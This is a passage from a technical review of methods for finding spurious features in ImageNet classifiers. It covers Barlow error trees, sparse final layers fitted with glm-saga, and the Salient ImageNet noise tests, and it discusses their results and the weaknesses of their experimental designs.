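Singla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fault. A network can rely on a spurious feature, such as the collar, or it can *overemphasize* a feature that belongs to the object, such as the purse's buckle, and fail when that feature is missing. A person has to judge which kind of fault Barlow has found. Singla and colleagues suggest adding photographs of ridgebacks without collars to the training data and masking some of the buckles, but they did not test either remedy.

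A leaf might also reveal no fault in the network. About a third of the baseball photographs fall in the leaf without stitching, and they account for nearly all of the errors. The network may overemphasize stitching, or a baseball without visible stitching may be hard to recognize.

These results come from ImageNet's training images because the validation set has only 50 per class. The inspected network was trained on the same training images, so its errors on new images may follow different patterns.

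### Robust and standard networks under inspection

To see how often Barlow produces something useful, Singla and colleagues took the tree for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and selected the leaf with the highest ER × EC. They called it *valid* if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and it covered more than 20 per cent of the errors. The table gives the share of classes with a valid leaf.

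| Inspected network | Grouping | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Label | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| Standard | Prediction | 21.1% | 64.9% |
| Robust | Label | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Robust | Prediction | 78.7% | 80.4% |

Barlow with a single split works much better on the robust network. This may be partly because robust networks make more errors, which leaves more room for a rise of 10 points, but the robust network also had better ALER − BER scores among classes with similar base error rates. Singla and colleagues consider the advantage intuitive because the features come from the robust network. Its mistakes follow from the values of those features, whereas a standard network's mistakes may depend on patterns that the robust network never learned.

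At depth 3 and with label grouping, the difference disappears. The robust network's share even falls, probably because the extra splits divide the errors among smaller leaves, so the best leaf no longer covers enough of them. The 90 per cent for the standard network is encouraging, but it only means that a combination of up to three robust features correlates with the errors. The standard network may not use those features.

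### What people made of the pictures

Singla and colleagues asked 312 online workers to describe features from 120 class groups, with ten features per group. Nearly all of the 1,200 visualizations received five answers, for a total of 5,971. Workers said the heatmap helped most in 43 per cent of answers, the feature attack in 18 per cent, both in 32 per cent and neither in 7 per cent. More than 800 of the features had average ratings above 3 for both ease and confidence.

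These are the workers' own ratings, and no one knows the right description of a feature, so confidence is weak evidence of understanding. One feature from the class "scuba diver" counted as easy, yet the five workers' short descriptions of it were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". Workers agreed more when the photographs contained few objects and these stood out clearly.

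The study also did not compare robust features with features from a standard network. Singla and colleagues compared the two by eye for five classes and found the robust features much easier to interpret, but left testing this with people to future research.

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft also spent an hour each with Barlow. Each used trees of depth 2 to examine two class groups, one with features that the online workers had found easy and one chosen at random. Ten could describe features in both groups, and the other four could do so in only one. In some of the failed cases, the feature seemed to stand for two things, such as sky and wires. In others, the participant could not work out how the feature's appearance related to its activation value. These participants wanted more than five example photographs.

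The participants noticed some surprising cues. One concluded that a feature used for "seat belt" looked like a hair detector, and another saw that the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. They most often proposed collecting more varied data as the remedy. They were enthusiastic about Barlow overall, but the study did not check whether their diagnoses were right or compare Barlow with browsing through the errors. They inspected a robust network, so the study provides little evidence about debugging standard networks.

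### A test with planted faults

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, checked Barlow against known answers. They define a *blindspot* as a set of images that share a meaningful description and on which a classifier does much worse. To plant one, they gave the wrong label to all matching training images, for example every photograph of an elephant with a person. They then measured what share of the planted blindspots each method recovered. All four methods look for groups of errors, but they describe the images with features from different networks:

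| Method | Source of the features | Synthetic images | COCO photographs | OpenImages photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | A robust network | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | The inspected network | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | The inspected network | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Barlow came last on all three, but the groups it did report on the synthetic images were usually genuine, with a false discovery rate of 3 per cent.

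PlaneSpot is Plumb and colleagues' own method, and blindspots that come from wrong labels may differ from natural ones. The low score on COCO is still a serious result, because the blindspots there were as simple as "zebras".

The trees in this test were also far deeper than the ones Barlow's users would see. In preliminary runs on synthetic images, Barlow recovered 48 per cent of the blindspots at a depth of 11 and 7 per cent at a depth of 3. The comparison puts small trees at a disadvantage, since each synthetic blindspot combined five to seven attributes and a tree of depth 3 can combine only three conditions. But it does show that Barlow finds fewer blindspots when its trees are kept small enough to read easily.

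Plumb and colleagues blame the decision tree, which can split on only one coordinate at a time. When Barlow missed a blindspot, it had most often put the blindspot's images in groups with too many unrelated ones. The robust features may also be partly responsible. Barlow differs from the other methods in both its features and its way of grouping, and the experiment did not vary them separately. The choice of features clearly matters, since Domino recovered 80 per cent of the synthetic blindspots with the inspected network's features and 64 per cent with CLIP's.

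They also criticize scoring a method by the error rate of the groups it returns, as ALER does. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10 per cent would get a perfect score, and its user would conclude that the network always fails on such photographs. Barlow's simple threshold rules make this less likely, because a leaf must also include the correctly classified photographs that satisfy its rule.

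Plumb and colleagues re-examined two of Barlow's findings using a two-dimensional map of a standard network's representation. For "hog", they confirmed that the network does worse on animals that aren't pink. For "tiger cat", they could not find the reported weakness on photographs without a close-up face. They instead found a weakness on grey cats indoors, along with a group of mislabelled photographs, which count as errors even when the network is right.

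### Correlation, and cues that cause no errors

Barlow's rules describe correlations. Suppose that most purses without a buckle are soft cloth bags. A network that ignores buckles but has trouble with cloth could then produce the same tree as one that relies on buckles. To tell the two apart, one would have to change only the buckle in a photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

This problem is worse when the inspected network is standard. Singla and colleagues say that the features are then attributes of the data and not necessarily part of what the inspected network computes. They say causal tests would be a valuable next step for this case.

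Even with perfect features, Barlow cannot detect when a network relies on a spurious cue that leads to right answers. As Singla and Feizi point out, such a cue leaves no errors to analyse. If almost every photograph of a drake (a male duck) shows water and a network relies on it, the water feature is about equally strong in the successes and the failures. It then has little mutual information with failure, so Barlow drops it before fitting the tree.

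A standard ResNet-50 seems to behave this way. It classified 95.4 per cent of the drake photographs correctly, but adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

Barlow can reveal a spurious cue only if enough photographs lack it and the network fails on them, as happened with the ridgebacks' collars.

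Later methods that group errors also miss cues that help accuracy. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), which proposes one such method, they typically use language-based models to explain the groups, so they no longer need robust features for that purpose. But they still search for groups with unusually many errors. For example, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which studies medical images, defines its target attributes as those whose images have a much higher error rate. Finding cues that help accuracy also requires examining how the network reaches its correct answers.

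## Sparse final layers that people can inspect

Every prediction comes from the final layer's weighted sums, so the weights give the exact contribution of each neural feature to a class's score. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 weights for each of its 1,000 classes, about two million in all, which is too many to inspect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the representation fixed and refitted the final layer so that most of its weights are exactly zero, leaving a few dozen features per class to examine.

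The sparse final layer uses the inspected network's own features, whereas Barlow takes its features from a second network. A feature with a large weight in the sparse layer therefore affects that layer's predictions, including the correct ones.

### Fitting the layer

The researchers ran every training image through the network once, kept the representations, and rescaled each feature to have mean zero and variance one. They then fitted a linear model with an *elastic-net* penalty. To predict a single number y from the features x of N images, the objective is

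$$\min_{\beta,\beta_0}\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_n\cdot\beta+\beta_0-y_n)^2+\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

Here β holds the weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between two parts. For classification, the usual loss on class probabilities replaces the squared error.

The second part of the penalty, ‖β‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pulls small weights toward zero as hard as large ones, so weak weights end up at exactly zero. The squared part pulls less as a weight shrinks, and alone it would leave nearly every weight slightly above or below zero. It is included so that strongly correlated features can enter the model together, because ‖β‖₁ alone might keep one of them and drop the rest.

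Suppose there are three features, uncorrelated with one another, whose correlations with a standardized y are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Each weight then depends only on its own feature's correlation ρ, and setting the derivative to zero gives, for positive ρ,

$$\beta=\frac{\max(\rho-\lambda\alpha,\;0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

With λ = 0.25 and α = 0.8, the formula subtracts 0.2 from each correlation and divides by 1.05. The first two features get weights of 0.7/1.05 ≈ 0.67 and 0.2/1.05 ≈ 0.19. The third gets a weight of zero because its correlation is below 0.2.

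Lowering λ step by step gives a series of models called the *regularization path*:

| λ | Weight for ρ = 0.9 | Weight for ρ = 0.4 | Weight for ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Features enter in order of usefulness, so the path also gives a ranking of them. The ranking is rough because features in a real representation are correlated, and a feature's place depends on which others have already entered.

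Wong and colleagues computed 100 models per path, lowering λ from the value at which every weight is zero to a thousandth of that value. From each path they chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the path's best, measured on a held-out 10 per cent of the training images. They call this threshold illustrative, and users can pick another.

Existing software could not fit such models at ImageNet's scale. The standard package, glmnet, took nearly 13 hours on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2,048 features each. The researchers' solver, *glm-saga*, took 33 minutes, though part of the gain comes from running on a graphics card instead of an ordinary processor. With only 1,000 images, glmnet was faster. After each gradient step on a small batch of images, glm-saga shrinks the weights much as in the toy formula, and this shrinking produces the exact zeros.

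The solver also stores the last gradient for every image to make its steps less noisy. Each of these gradients has two million entries for ImageNet, but in a linear model the gradient is the representation multiplied by one error per class, so storing 1,000 numbers per image is enough. Computing the full ImageNet path takes about six hours.

### What ten features can account for

Someone short of time might look only at the dense layer's largest weights instead of making it sparse. To find out how much that would miss, Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy with only the ten largest weights for each class, then with only the remaining weights.

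| Network | Final layer | All features | Top ten per class | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Standard | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Robust | Dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Robust | Sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

The two right-hand columns correspond to two criteria for a good explanation listed in Wong's (2022) lecture notes *Explainabilty*. An explanation should be sufficient, meaning that it covers the whole prediction, and necessary, meaning that the model cannot make the prediction without it. The top ten features of the standard network's dense layer meet neither criterion. Using only those ten lowers accuracy by 15.6 points, and the other 2,038 features still reach 55.2 per cent accuracy without them. In the sparse layer, ten features are nearly sufficient, and accuracy is low without them.

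*CI-CBM* (2026), which concerns classifiers that learn new classes over time, gives an example of the same problem. A dense final layer classified a photograph correctly, but each of the top-ranked concepts contributed only slightly, and most of the score came from the many lower-ranked ones.

The robust network does worse on this test than the standard one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use robust features because they are readable. The top ten features recover 97 per cent of the sparse layer's accuracy in the standard network but only 76 per cent in the robust one. With dense layers, the shares are 79 and 47 per cent. In the robust network's dense layer, the top ten features are less accurate than the remaining features.

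One likely reason is that the robust network spreads its evidence over more features. The sparse robust layer used in two of the human studies had about 39 features per class, whereas the researchers report that an ImageNet layer can be accurate with about 20. A person who looks at ten readable features of such a network therefore sees only about a quarter of the features the layer uses for a class. The number of classes also seems to matter. On Places-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, the robust network's sparse layer scored 76.6 per cent with ten features and 77.8 per cent with all of them.

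In the table, making the final layer sparse lowers accuracy by 1.8 points in the standard network and 1.2 in the robust one. Adversarial training lowers it by 12.8 points even before the final layer is made sparse.

### Guessing the network's choice

A short list of features may preserve accuracy without helping people understand the network. To test whether it helps, Wong and colleagues had online workers predict a network's behaviour from pictures of its features. They used a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 because feature visualizations of standard networks are often hard to make out.

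Each task concerned one of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, which the workers were not told. They saw:

- visualizations of five features, drawn at random from those with more than 5 per cent of the largest weight for that class;
- the importance of each feature, on a scale from 0 to 100;
- three photographs to which the network gave clearly different probabilities of belonging to the class.

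The workers had to choose which of three photographs best matched the pictures. An answer counted as correct if the network gave that photograph the highest probability, regardless of what it showed. Hiding the class name was sensible, because a worker who read "car" would have picked the photograph that best showed a car.

| Photograph the network ranked highest | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
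| All tasks | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belongs to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Random guessing would score 33.3 per cent. The last row is the most interesting for debugging because workers given the sparse layer often predicted the network's output even when it was wrong.

The comparison isn't quite even, because five features out of about 39 are a fair sample of what the sparse layer uses, while the dense layer presumably has many more features above the 5 per cent threshold. Five of those reveal less about the layer, however readable each one is. The study therefore shows that people learn more from a quick look at a sparse layer than at a dense one. It doesn't test whether robust features are more readable than standard ones, because both layers used the same robust representation.

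### Naming what two classes share

To search for spurious cues, Wong and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 and replaced the visualizations with photographs. Photographs from one class have many things in common, and only some of those things activate a given feature. So they looked for features with a substantial weight for two classes, such as "marimba" and "ice lolly", and showed workers the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most.

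The workers saw the class names this time. They said whether all six photographs shared a pattern, described it in a few words, and judged for each class whether it was part of the object or of its surroundings. The researchers counted a pattern as spurious for a class if workers judged it part of the surroundings. The answer can rightly differ between the two classes, since water is part of a fountain but only tends to appear with a snorkel.

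Workers could name a shared pattern in 20 per cent more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. They most often named colours and shapes. They also judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious.

Two classes isolate the trigger better than one, but they still leave it uncertain. Nobody marked where the pattern appeared in the photographs. Workers could write "water" whether the feature responds to ripples, the colour blue, or something that floats. For a cue such as "red", a marked region would at least show whether the red belongs to the object.

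The researchers checked some of the descriptions by editing photographs. Workers had named a chain-link fence as a spurious pattern for "ballplayer", the ImageNet class for baseball players. According to *Debuggable Deep Networks*, a blog post about the paper, the researchers pasted such a fence into the background of photographs of people playing basketball and tennis. The network had correctly labelled these "basketball" and "racket", but with the fence it changed its answer to "ballplayer". Adding water likewise produced "snorkel".

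This is the kind of causal test that Barlow lacked, and it can expose a cue that normally helps the network get the right answer. Wong and colleagues say the test worked consistently with the sparse layer, but they present selected examples and no success rate. Editing the background also removes the original one, so pasting in an unrelated background would have been a useful control.

### Errors that one feature can undo

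With a linear final layer, it is also possible to work out which feature tipped a particular mistake. Suppose the network predicts class p for an image whose true label is l. The contribution of feature i to this mistake is

$$\gamma_i=(W_{p,i}-W_{l,i})\,R(x)_i$$

The gap between the two logits is the sum of all the features' γ's plus the difference between the two bias terms. Setting feature i to zero narrows the gap by γ_i. If the largest γ exceeds the gap, zeroing that feature puts the true class's logit above that of the originally predicted class, and the prediction becomes correct unless a third class now has the highest logit.

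Wong and colleagues report that removing a single feature corrects over 30 per cent of the sparse ImageNet layer's misclassifications. For the robust network in their human study, the figure was 26 per cent, or 5,673 images. Many of these will have been close decisions, where a modest contribution from the feature was enough to change the prediction, even if it wasn't the main evidence for the wrong class.

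The researchers then asked workers whether they could see the cause of the error. They showed workers 1,330 of the 5,673 images, each with two feature visualizations and no class names. One visualization showed the feature that most favoured the true class. The other showed either the feature responsible for the error or one chosen at random from all 2,048.

| Second picture | Workers said it matched the image | Workers said it matched better than the true class's feature |
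|---|---|---|
| Feature responsible for the error | 70.7% | 60.1% |
| Random feature | 16.6% | 10.6% |

In most of these cases, people could see in the photograph what had caused the network's mistake. One mistake came from a feature for red tips, which the network associates with maracas, and the researchers suggest adding photographs of maracas without red tips to the training data.

Workers often preferred the wrong class's feature, but this result is harder to interpret. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and the network may have predicted one that is really there. The random feature is also an easy control to beat, since most of the 2,048 features are unrelated to a given photograph. A feature that was active in the image but did not affect the error would have been a stricter control.

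The network tended to confuse two classes more often when they shared more features in the sparse layer. The robust network confused "pier" and "suspension bridge" in 16 per cent of cases in one direction and 24 per cent in the other, and people can inspect the features these classes share to see why.

### A different final layer is a different model

Someone who inspects the sparse final layer to debug the original classifier is inspecting a different classifier. The two share a representation and have similar accuracy, but accuracies of 74.0 and 72.2 per cent only guarantee that both are right on at least 46 per cent of the photographs. In practice they surely agree far more often than that.

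Some evidence suggests that the faults carry over to the dense layer, which the edited photographs also fooled in some cases. In the paper's language experiments, adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made a comment filter with a sparse final layer pass 74.4 per cent of them as harmless. The original filter passed 62.2 per cent of the same comments.

Not finding a spurious pattern in the sparse layer is much weaker evidence about the dense layer than finding one. If the sparse layer gives no weight to fences, the dense layer may still give them some, because the penalty removes features that add little to accuracy once the others are in the model. The smaller share of spurious patterns in the sparse layer is consistent with this.

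The simplest answer is to deploy the sparse version, and Wong and colleagues present their method as a way to build networks that are easier to debug. People then inspect the same model that is in use. For the standard ResNet-50, this lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, which seems worthwhile, but an auditor examining somebody else's classifier can't choose which version is deployed.

### Later sparse layers

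Twenty or 39 features per class are still a lot to keep in mind, and later researchers have tried to reduce the number to five. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, first ran glm-saga with that limit, and the model lost much of its accuracy. They then fine-tuned the rest of the network so that the features adapted to the sparse layer. They also added a loss that encourages features to respond to different places in the image.

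| Final layer of a ResNet-50 | Features available | Features per class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% |
| glm-saga, features left as they were | 2,048 | At most 5 | 58.0% |
| Sparse, features fine-tuned | 2,048 | 5 | 76.7% |
| Sparse, features fine-tuned | 50 | 5 | 72.8% |

Fine-tuning recovers all the lost accuracy, but it makes the model differ more from the original because it changes the representation as well as the final layer. The new classifier is easier to inspect, but it can't be used to explain the old one.

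The last row matters because somebody has to interpret every feature that any class uses. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) found that glm-saga with five features per class still used 809 different features across 200 bird species. The paper also criticizes glm-saga for choosing features by local, step-by-step optimization and for producing weights of many different sizes, which makes classes hard to compare. Its alternative solves one global optimization problem that picks, for example, 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class, with every weight either 0 or 1. Each class's logit is then the sum of its five features, and two classes differ only in the features they don't share. The resulting model separates Rottweilers from Dobermans by a single feature on the head. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same design to large pretrained vision models.

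Other work changes how the final layer is fitted or which features it uses. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports higher accuracy than glm-saga at equal sparsity. After fine-tuning, its method reached 75.7 per cent on ImageNet with 0.24 per cent of the final layer's weights, or about five per class if there are 2,048 features. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) keeps the elastic net and glm-saga, with α = 0.99 and 25 to 35 weights per class, but adds a layer of named concepts before the final layer. People then don't have to interpret pictures, provided that each unit responds to what its name suggests.

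None of this ensures that a feature has only one meaning. Wong warns in the lecture notes that a neuron can encode many things besides the pattern that activates it most. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the five-feature design on a mixture of bird and car photographs, and found single features that responded to both. For each feature, they recorded which units deeper in the network were on or off when the feature was active, and grouped the images by these patterns. The groups separated the birds from the cars perfectly, although the procedure had no information about which dataset an image came from.

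They then split each mixed feature into separate concepts and assigned the classes to those concepts. To measure the benefit on ImageNet, they had the model list possible classes for each image, with lists long enough to include the right class 88 per cent of the time. A feature with two meanings lengthens the list because it raises the scores of unrelated classes. After the split, the lists were 66 per cent as long as before.

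A network with 50 features for 200 classes has to use the same features for several classes, so it may mix several meanings in one feature more than a ResNet-50 with all 2,048 features does. This mixing would also matter in the larger network. If people see no pattern common to two classes that share a feature, the feature may be responding to something different in each class, and a large weight in a sparse layer would not reveal this.

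When a network must stay unchanged, the remaining obstacle is the labour of inspecting it. The robust network's sparse layer uses 39 features for each of 1,000 classes, which gives about 39,000 class-feature pairs, any of which could be a spurious cue. Wong and colleagues had workers examine 1,000 pairs of classes for each layer. Singla and Feizi narrowed the list to a few features per class and had people label them across much of ImageNet, using heatmaps that showed where each feature was active.

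## Salient ImageNet and the marking of core and spurious features

Singla and Feizi wanted to find the spurious cues of any classifier, including those that Barlow misses because they cause no errors. They therefore ranked features by how much they add to a class's score, whether or not the prediction is correct.

### Five features for each class

The features again come from a robust ResNet-50. For a class i, Singla and Feizi took the training images that the robust network assigns to that class, averaged each neural feature j over them, and multiplied the average by the feature's weight in the final layer:

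$$\text{importance}_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j}$$

Suppose one neuron has a mean activation of 0.5 and a weight of 1.2, and another has a mean activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.2. Their *feature importances* are 0.6 and 0.4, so the less active neuron ranks first.

Since the final layer is linear, the importances of all the features and the bias term add up exactly to the class's average logit on those images. However, the ranking doesn't show which features distinguish the class from others. A feature that was active in every image and had the same weight for every class could rank high without affecting any prediction. The ranking also describes only the robust network, not the network being inspected.

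Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. They chose the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy, so the classes were not a random sample of ImageNet.

### What the workers judged

Online workers saw two panels for each pair of class and feature. One showed the five photographs that most activated the feature among those the robust network assigned to the class, each with a heatmap and a feature attack. The other described the class with its name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three more photographs. Five workers decided whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose either separate object or background, Singla and Feizi labelled the feature spurious for that class. Otherwise, they labelled it core.

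In early trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognizable as a dog. Singla and Feizi avoided this problem by instead asking whether the attribute belonged to the object.

The heatmaps improve on the study by Wong and colleagues, in which nobody marked where the shared pattern was. The workers also relied mainly on the heatmaps. In their written reasons, they used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, only 29 times. They were following instructions, which told them to use the feature attack when the heatmap was unclear. The labels therefore depend mainly on where a feature is active and much less on what it responds to there.

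The workers judged 160 features to be spurious and 1,000 to be core. In 93 classes, at least one of the five features was spurious, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". Spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so Singla and Feizi say that a thorough search may have to go below rank five. A class with no spurious feature in this dataset could easily have one at rank six. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may miss cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, because heatmaps and feature attacks can't display them.

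### From five photographs to 65

The workers had judged each feature from only five photographs. To get more images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 (about 5 per cent) in the class's training set that activated the feature most. They used the feature's activation map, the grid used to draw the heatmap, as a *soft mask* with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.

This works only if the map marks the same attribute in all 65 images. To check this, workers compared the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95 per cent), most workers said the heatmaps in both groups marked the same thing. The study did not check the core features.

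The resulting dataset has 52,521 images, or about 226 per class. This is fewer than the 325 that five features with 65 images each would give, because the same photograph often ranks high for several features. The masks are rough because they come from a 7 by 7 grid, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover the whole attribute.

### Adding noise to one region

The dataset makes it possible to test any classifier by disturbing one region of a photograph and measuring how far accuracy falls. With random noise z and a mask m, the altered image is

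$$x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Singla and Feizi mostly used σ = 0.25. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.125 where it is 0.5, and pixels where the mask is 0 stay the same.

Painting the region black would remove the cue more completely, but the networks had never trained on photographs with black patches, so their accuracy might fall because the images are unfamiliar rather than because the cue is gone. Noise at this level leaves the content visible to people, so there is less reason for a network's prediction to change, and a badly placed mask does less damage. Noisy patches are also somewhat unfamiliar, so noise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

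*Core accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy when noise is added to the spurious regions, leaving the core features clean. *Spurious accuracy* is its accuracy when noise is added to the core regions. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. If an image has several masks of the same kind, each pixel gets the highest value among them.

The standard ResNet-50 showed the opposite pattern for "drake", the case mentioned earlier, where noise on the water reduced accuracy far more than noise on the bird. Each figure is based on 65 photographs. The largest drop for a core region was 4.6 percentage points, or three photographs, and the smallest for a spurious region was 41.5 points, or 27 photographs.

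In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because one such pair is enough for a class to count, even if noise on another of its core regions reduces accuracy as much as noise on the spurious region.

Singla and Feizi also averaged results over classes for four standard networks: a ResNet-50, a Wide ResNet-50 and two sizes of EfficientNet. At every noise level, each network lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two, which they find unsurprising because ordinary training includes no information about which regions belong to the object.

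### Other explanations for the similar losses

Reliance on context could explain this result, but so could flaws in the test. If a background mask also covers part of the object, noise on the "background" damages the object too, and the two kinds of loss become more alike.

The amount of noise was also unequal. Backgrounds tend to fill more of the picture than a bird's head does, so the same σ adds more noise in total. Singla and Feizi checked this for the ResNet-50 on 15 of the 34 classes. Where one region had received less noise, they raised σ there until the ℓ2 size of the change was about the same for both. These are some of the results, as drops in accuracy in percentage points:

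| Class | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, equal total noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band aid | 43.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 (already equal) |
| Wok | 46.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Bulbul | 27.7 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| Coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

Singla and Feizi describe the trends as similar after this correction, which is true of most classes but not all. In 11 of the 15, including drake, the loss of accuracy is still larger for the spurious region, though the difference stays above 20 points in only seven. In the other four (the three birds at the bottom of the table and the jacamar), the loss is now as large or larger for the core region.

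Equal total noise isn't obviously fairer either, because putting as much noise on a small head as on a wide stretch of water requires much stronger noise at each pixel of the head. The results for classes such as "band aid" and "wok" are convincing because they are the same under both definitions of equal noise, while the result for the house finch depends on which definition is used.

This check covered individual classes, not the averages for the four networks. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) found further problems with those averages. An image has a mask for a feature only if it is among the 65 images that activate that feature most, so the two accuracies were measured on different images. They also came from different classes, since only 93 classes had a spurious region to disturb, while nearly all of the 232 had a core region. The masks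 also overlapped, and in one published example the spurious mask covers much of the object.

For the revised test, they used only images with a core mask. The mask often missed part of the object, so they enlarged it by 30 pixels in every direction and treated everything outside the enlarged mask as spurious. The networks below include three architectures from the original comparison, a robust network, and DeiT-B, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

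| Network | No noise | Noise off the object (core accuracy) | Noise on the object (spurious accuracy) | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 81.4% | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (ε = 3) | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |

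The standard ResNet-50 now loses 34.6 points from noise on the object and only 7.8 from noise elsewhere. So on average it does distinguish the object from its surroundings, and the original result was probably due largely to how the test was set up.

The revised test has its own bias. Its margin of 30 pixels is wide for a 224 by 224 image, so fingers holding a band aid would largely count as part of the band aid. The result is also an average over 985 classes, and workers had found a spurious feature in only about a third of them, so the average can't rule out strong reliance on context in a class such as "drake".

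### Comparing networks that tolerate noise differently

A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise falls, so its two accuracies will be close together even if it relies entirely on the object. *Relative core sensitivity* (RCS) corrects for this. If ā is the average of the two accuracies, then

$$\text{RCS}=\frac{\text{core accuracy}-\text{spurious accuracy}}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)}$$

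The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. For the ResNet-50, the average is 71.0 per cent and the largest possible gap is 57.9 points. The actual gap is 26.9 points, which gives a ratio of 0.46.

Singla and colleagues tested 42 networks. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, which they take to mean that transformers rely more on spurious features. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, so robust networks seem to rely on context somewhat more than standard ones.

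The result for transformers is less certain than it sounds because it compares two small losses. DeiT-B loses 1.1 points of accuracy from noise off the object and 4.1 points from noise on it, so the noise may equally have been too weak to show what the network uses. Comparisons for a single cue have the same problem. Noise on a spurious region for "three-toed sloth" lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by 64.6 points and that of a ViT-B/32 transformer by only 4.6. The transformer may depend less on the cue, or it may be more robust to the noise.

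### All 1,000 classes

The same paper extended the dataset to all of ImageNet. Workers judged the top five features for the other 768 classes in the same way, which brought the total to 5,000 class-feature pairs. The paper counts 4,370 of these as core and 630 as spurious, though its separate figures for the old and new classes add up to 628 spurious pairs. At least one feature was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15 classes.

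One feature that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski". A list of spurious features therefore needs to include the classes for which each feature is spurious.

Singla and colleagues also checked the masks on more images. For each feature, they took the 260 images that activated it most, or 20 per cent of the class. Workers compared 15 of these, including the five with the lowest activation. The masks passed for 96.5 per cent of core features but only 86.8 per cent of spurious ones, which is one reason the revised noise test uses only core masks.

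The extended dataset, *Salient ImageNet-1M*, divides ImageNet's training images into 226,946 for testing and 1,054,221 for training. Most pretrained networks were therefore trained on the test images, which helps explain accuracies above 90 per cent without noise. The masks in the training part are also less reliable, because nobody checked masks beyond the top 260 images per feature.

### Training against spurious regions

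With masks for a million images, one can try to correct the fault as well as measure it. *Core Risk Minimization* changes the training objective so that the network has to give the right answer when noise covers everything outside the core mask c:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z}\;L\big(\theta,\;x+z\odot(1-c),\;y\big)\Big]$$

If an image has no known core region, c is set to 1 everywhere and the objective becomes the ordinary one. This is deliberate, because a spurious cue can be the best evidence available. For example, when most of a match is outside the picture, the flame may be the only sign of the match.

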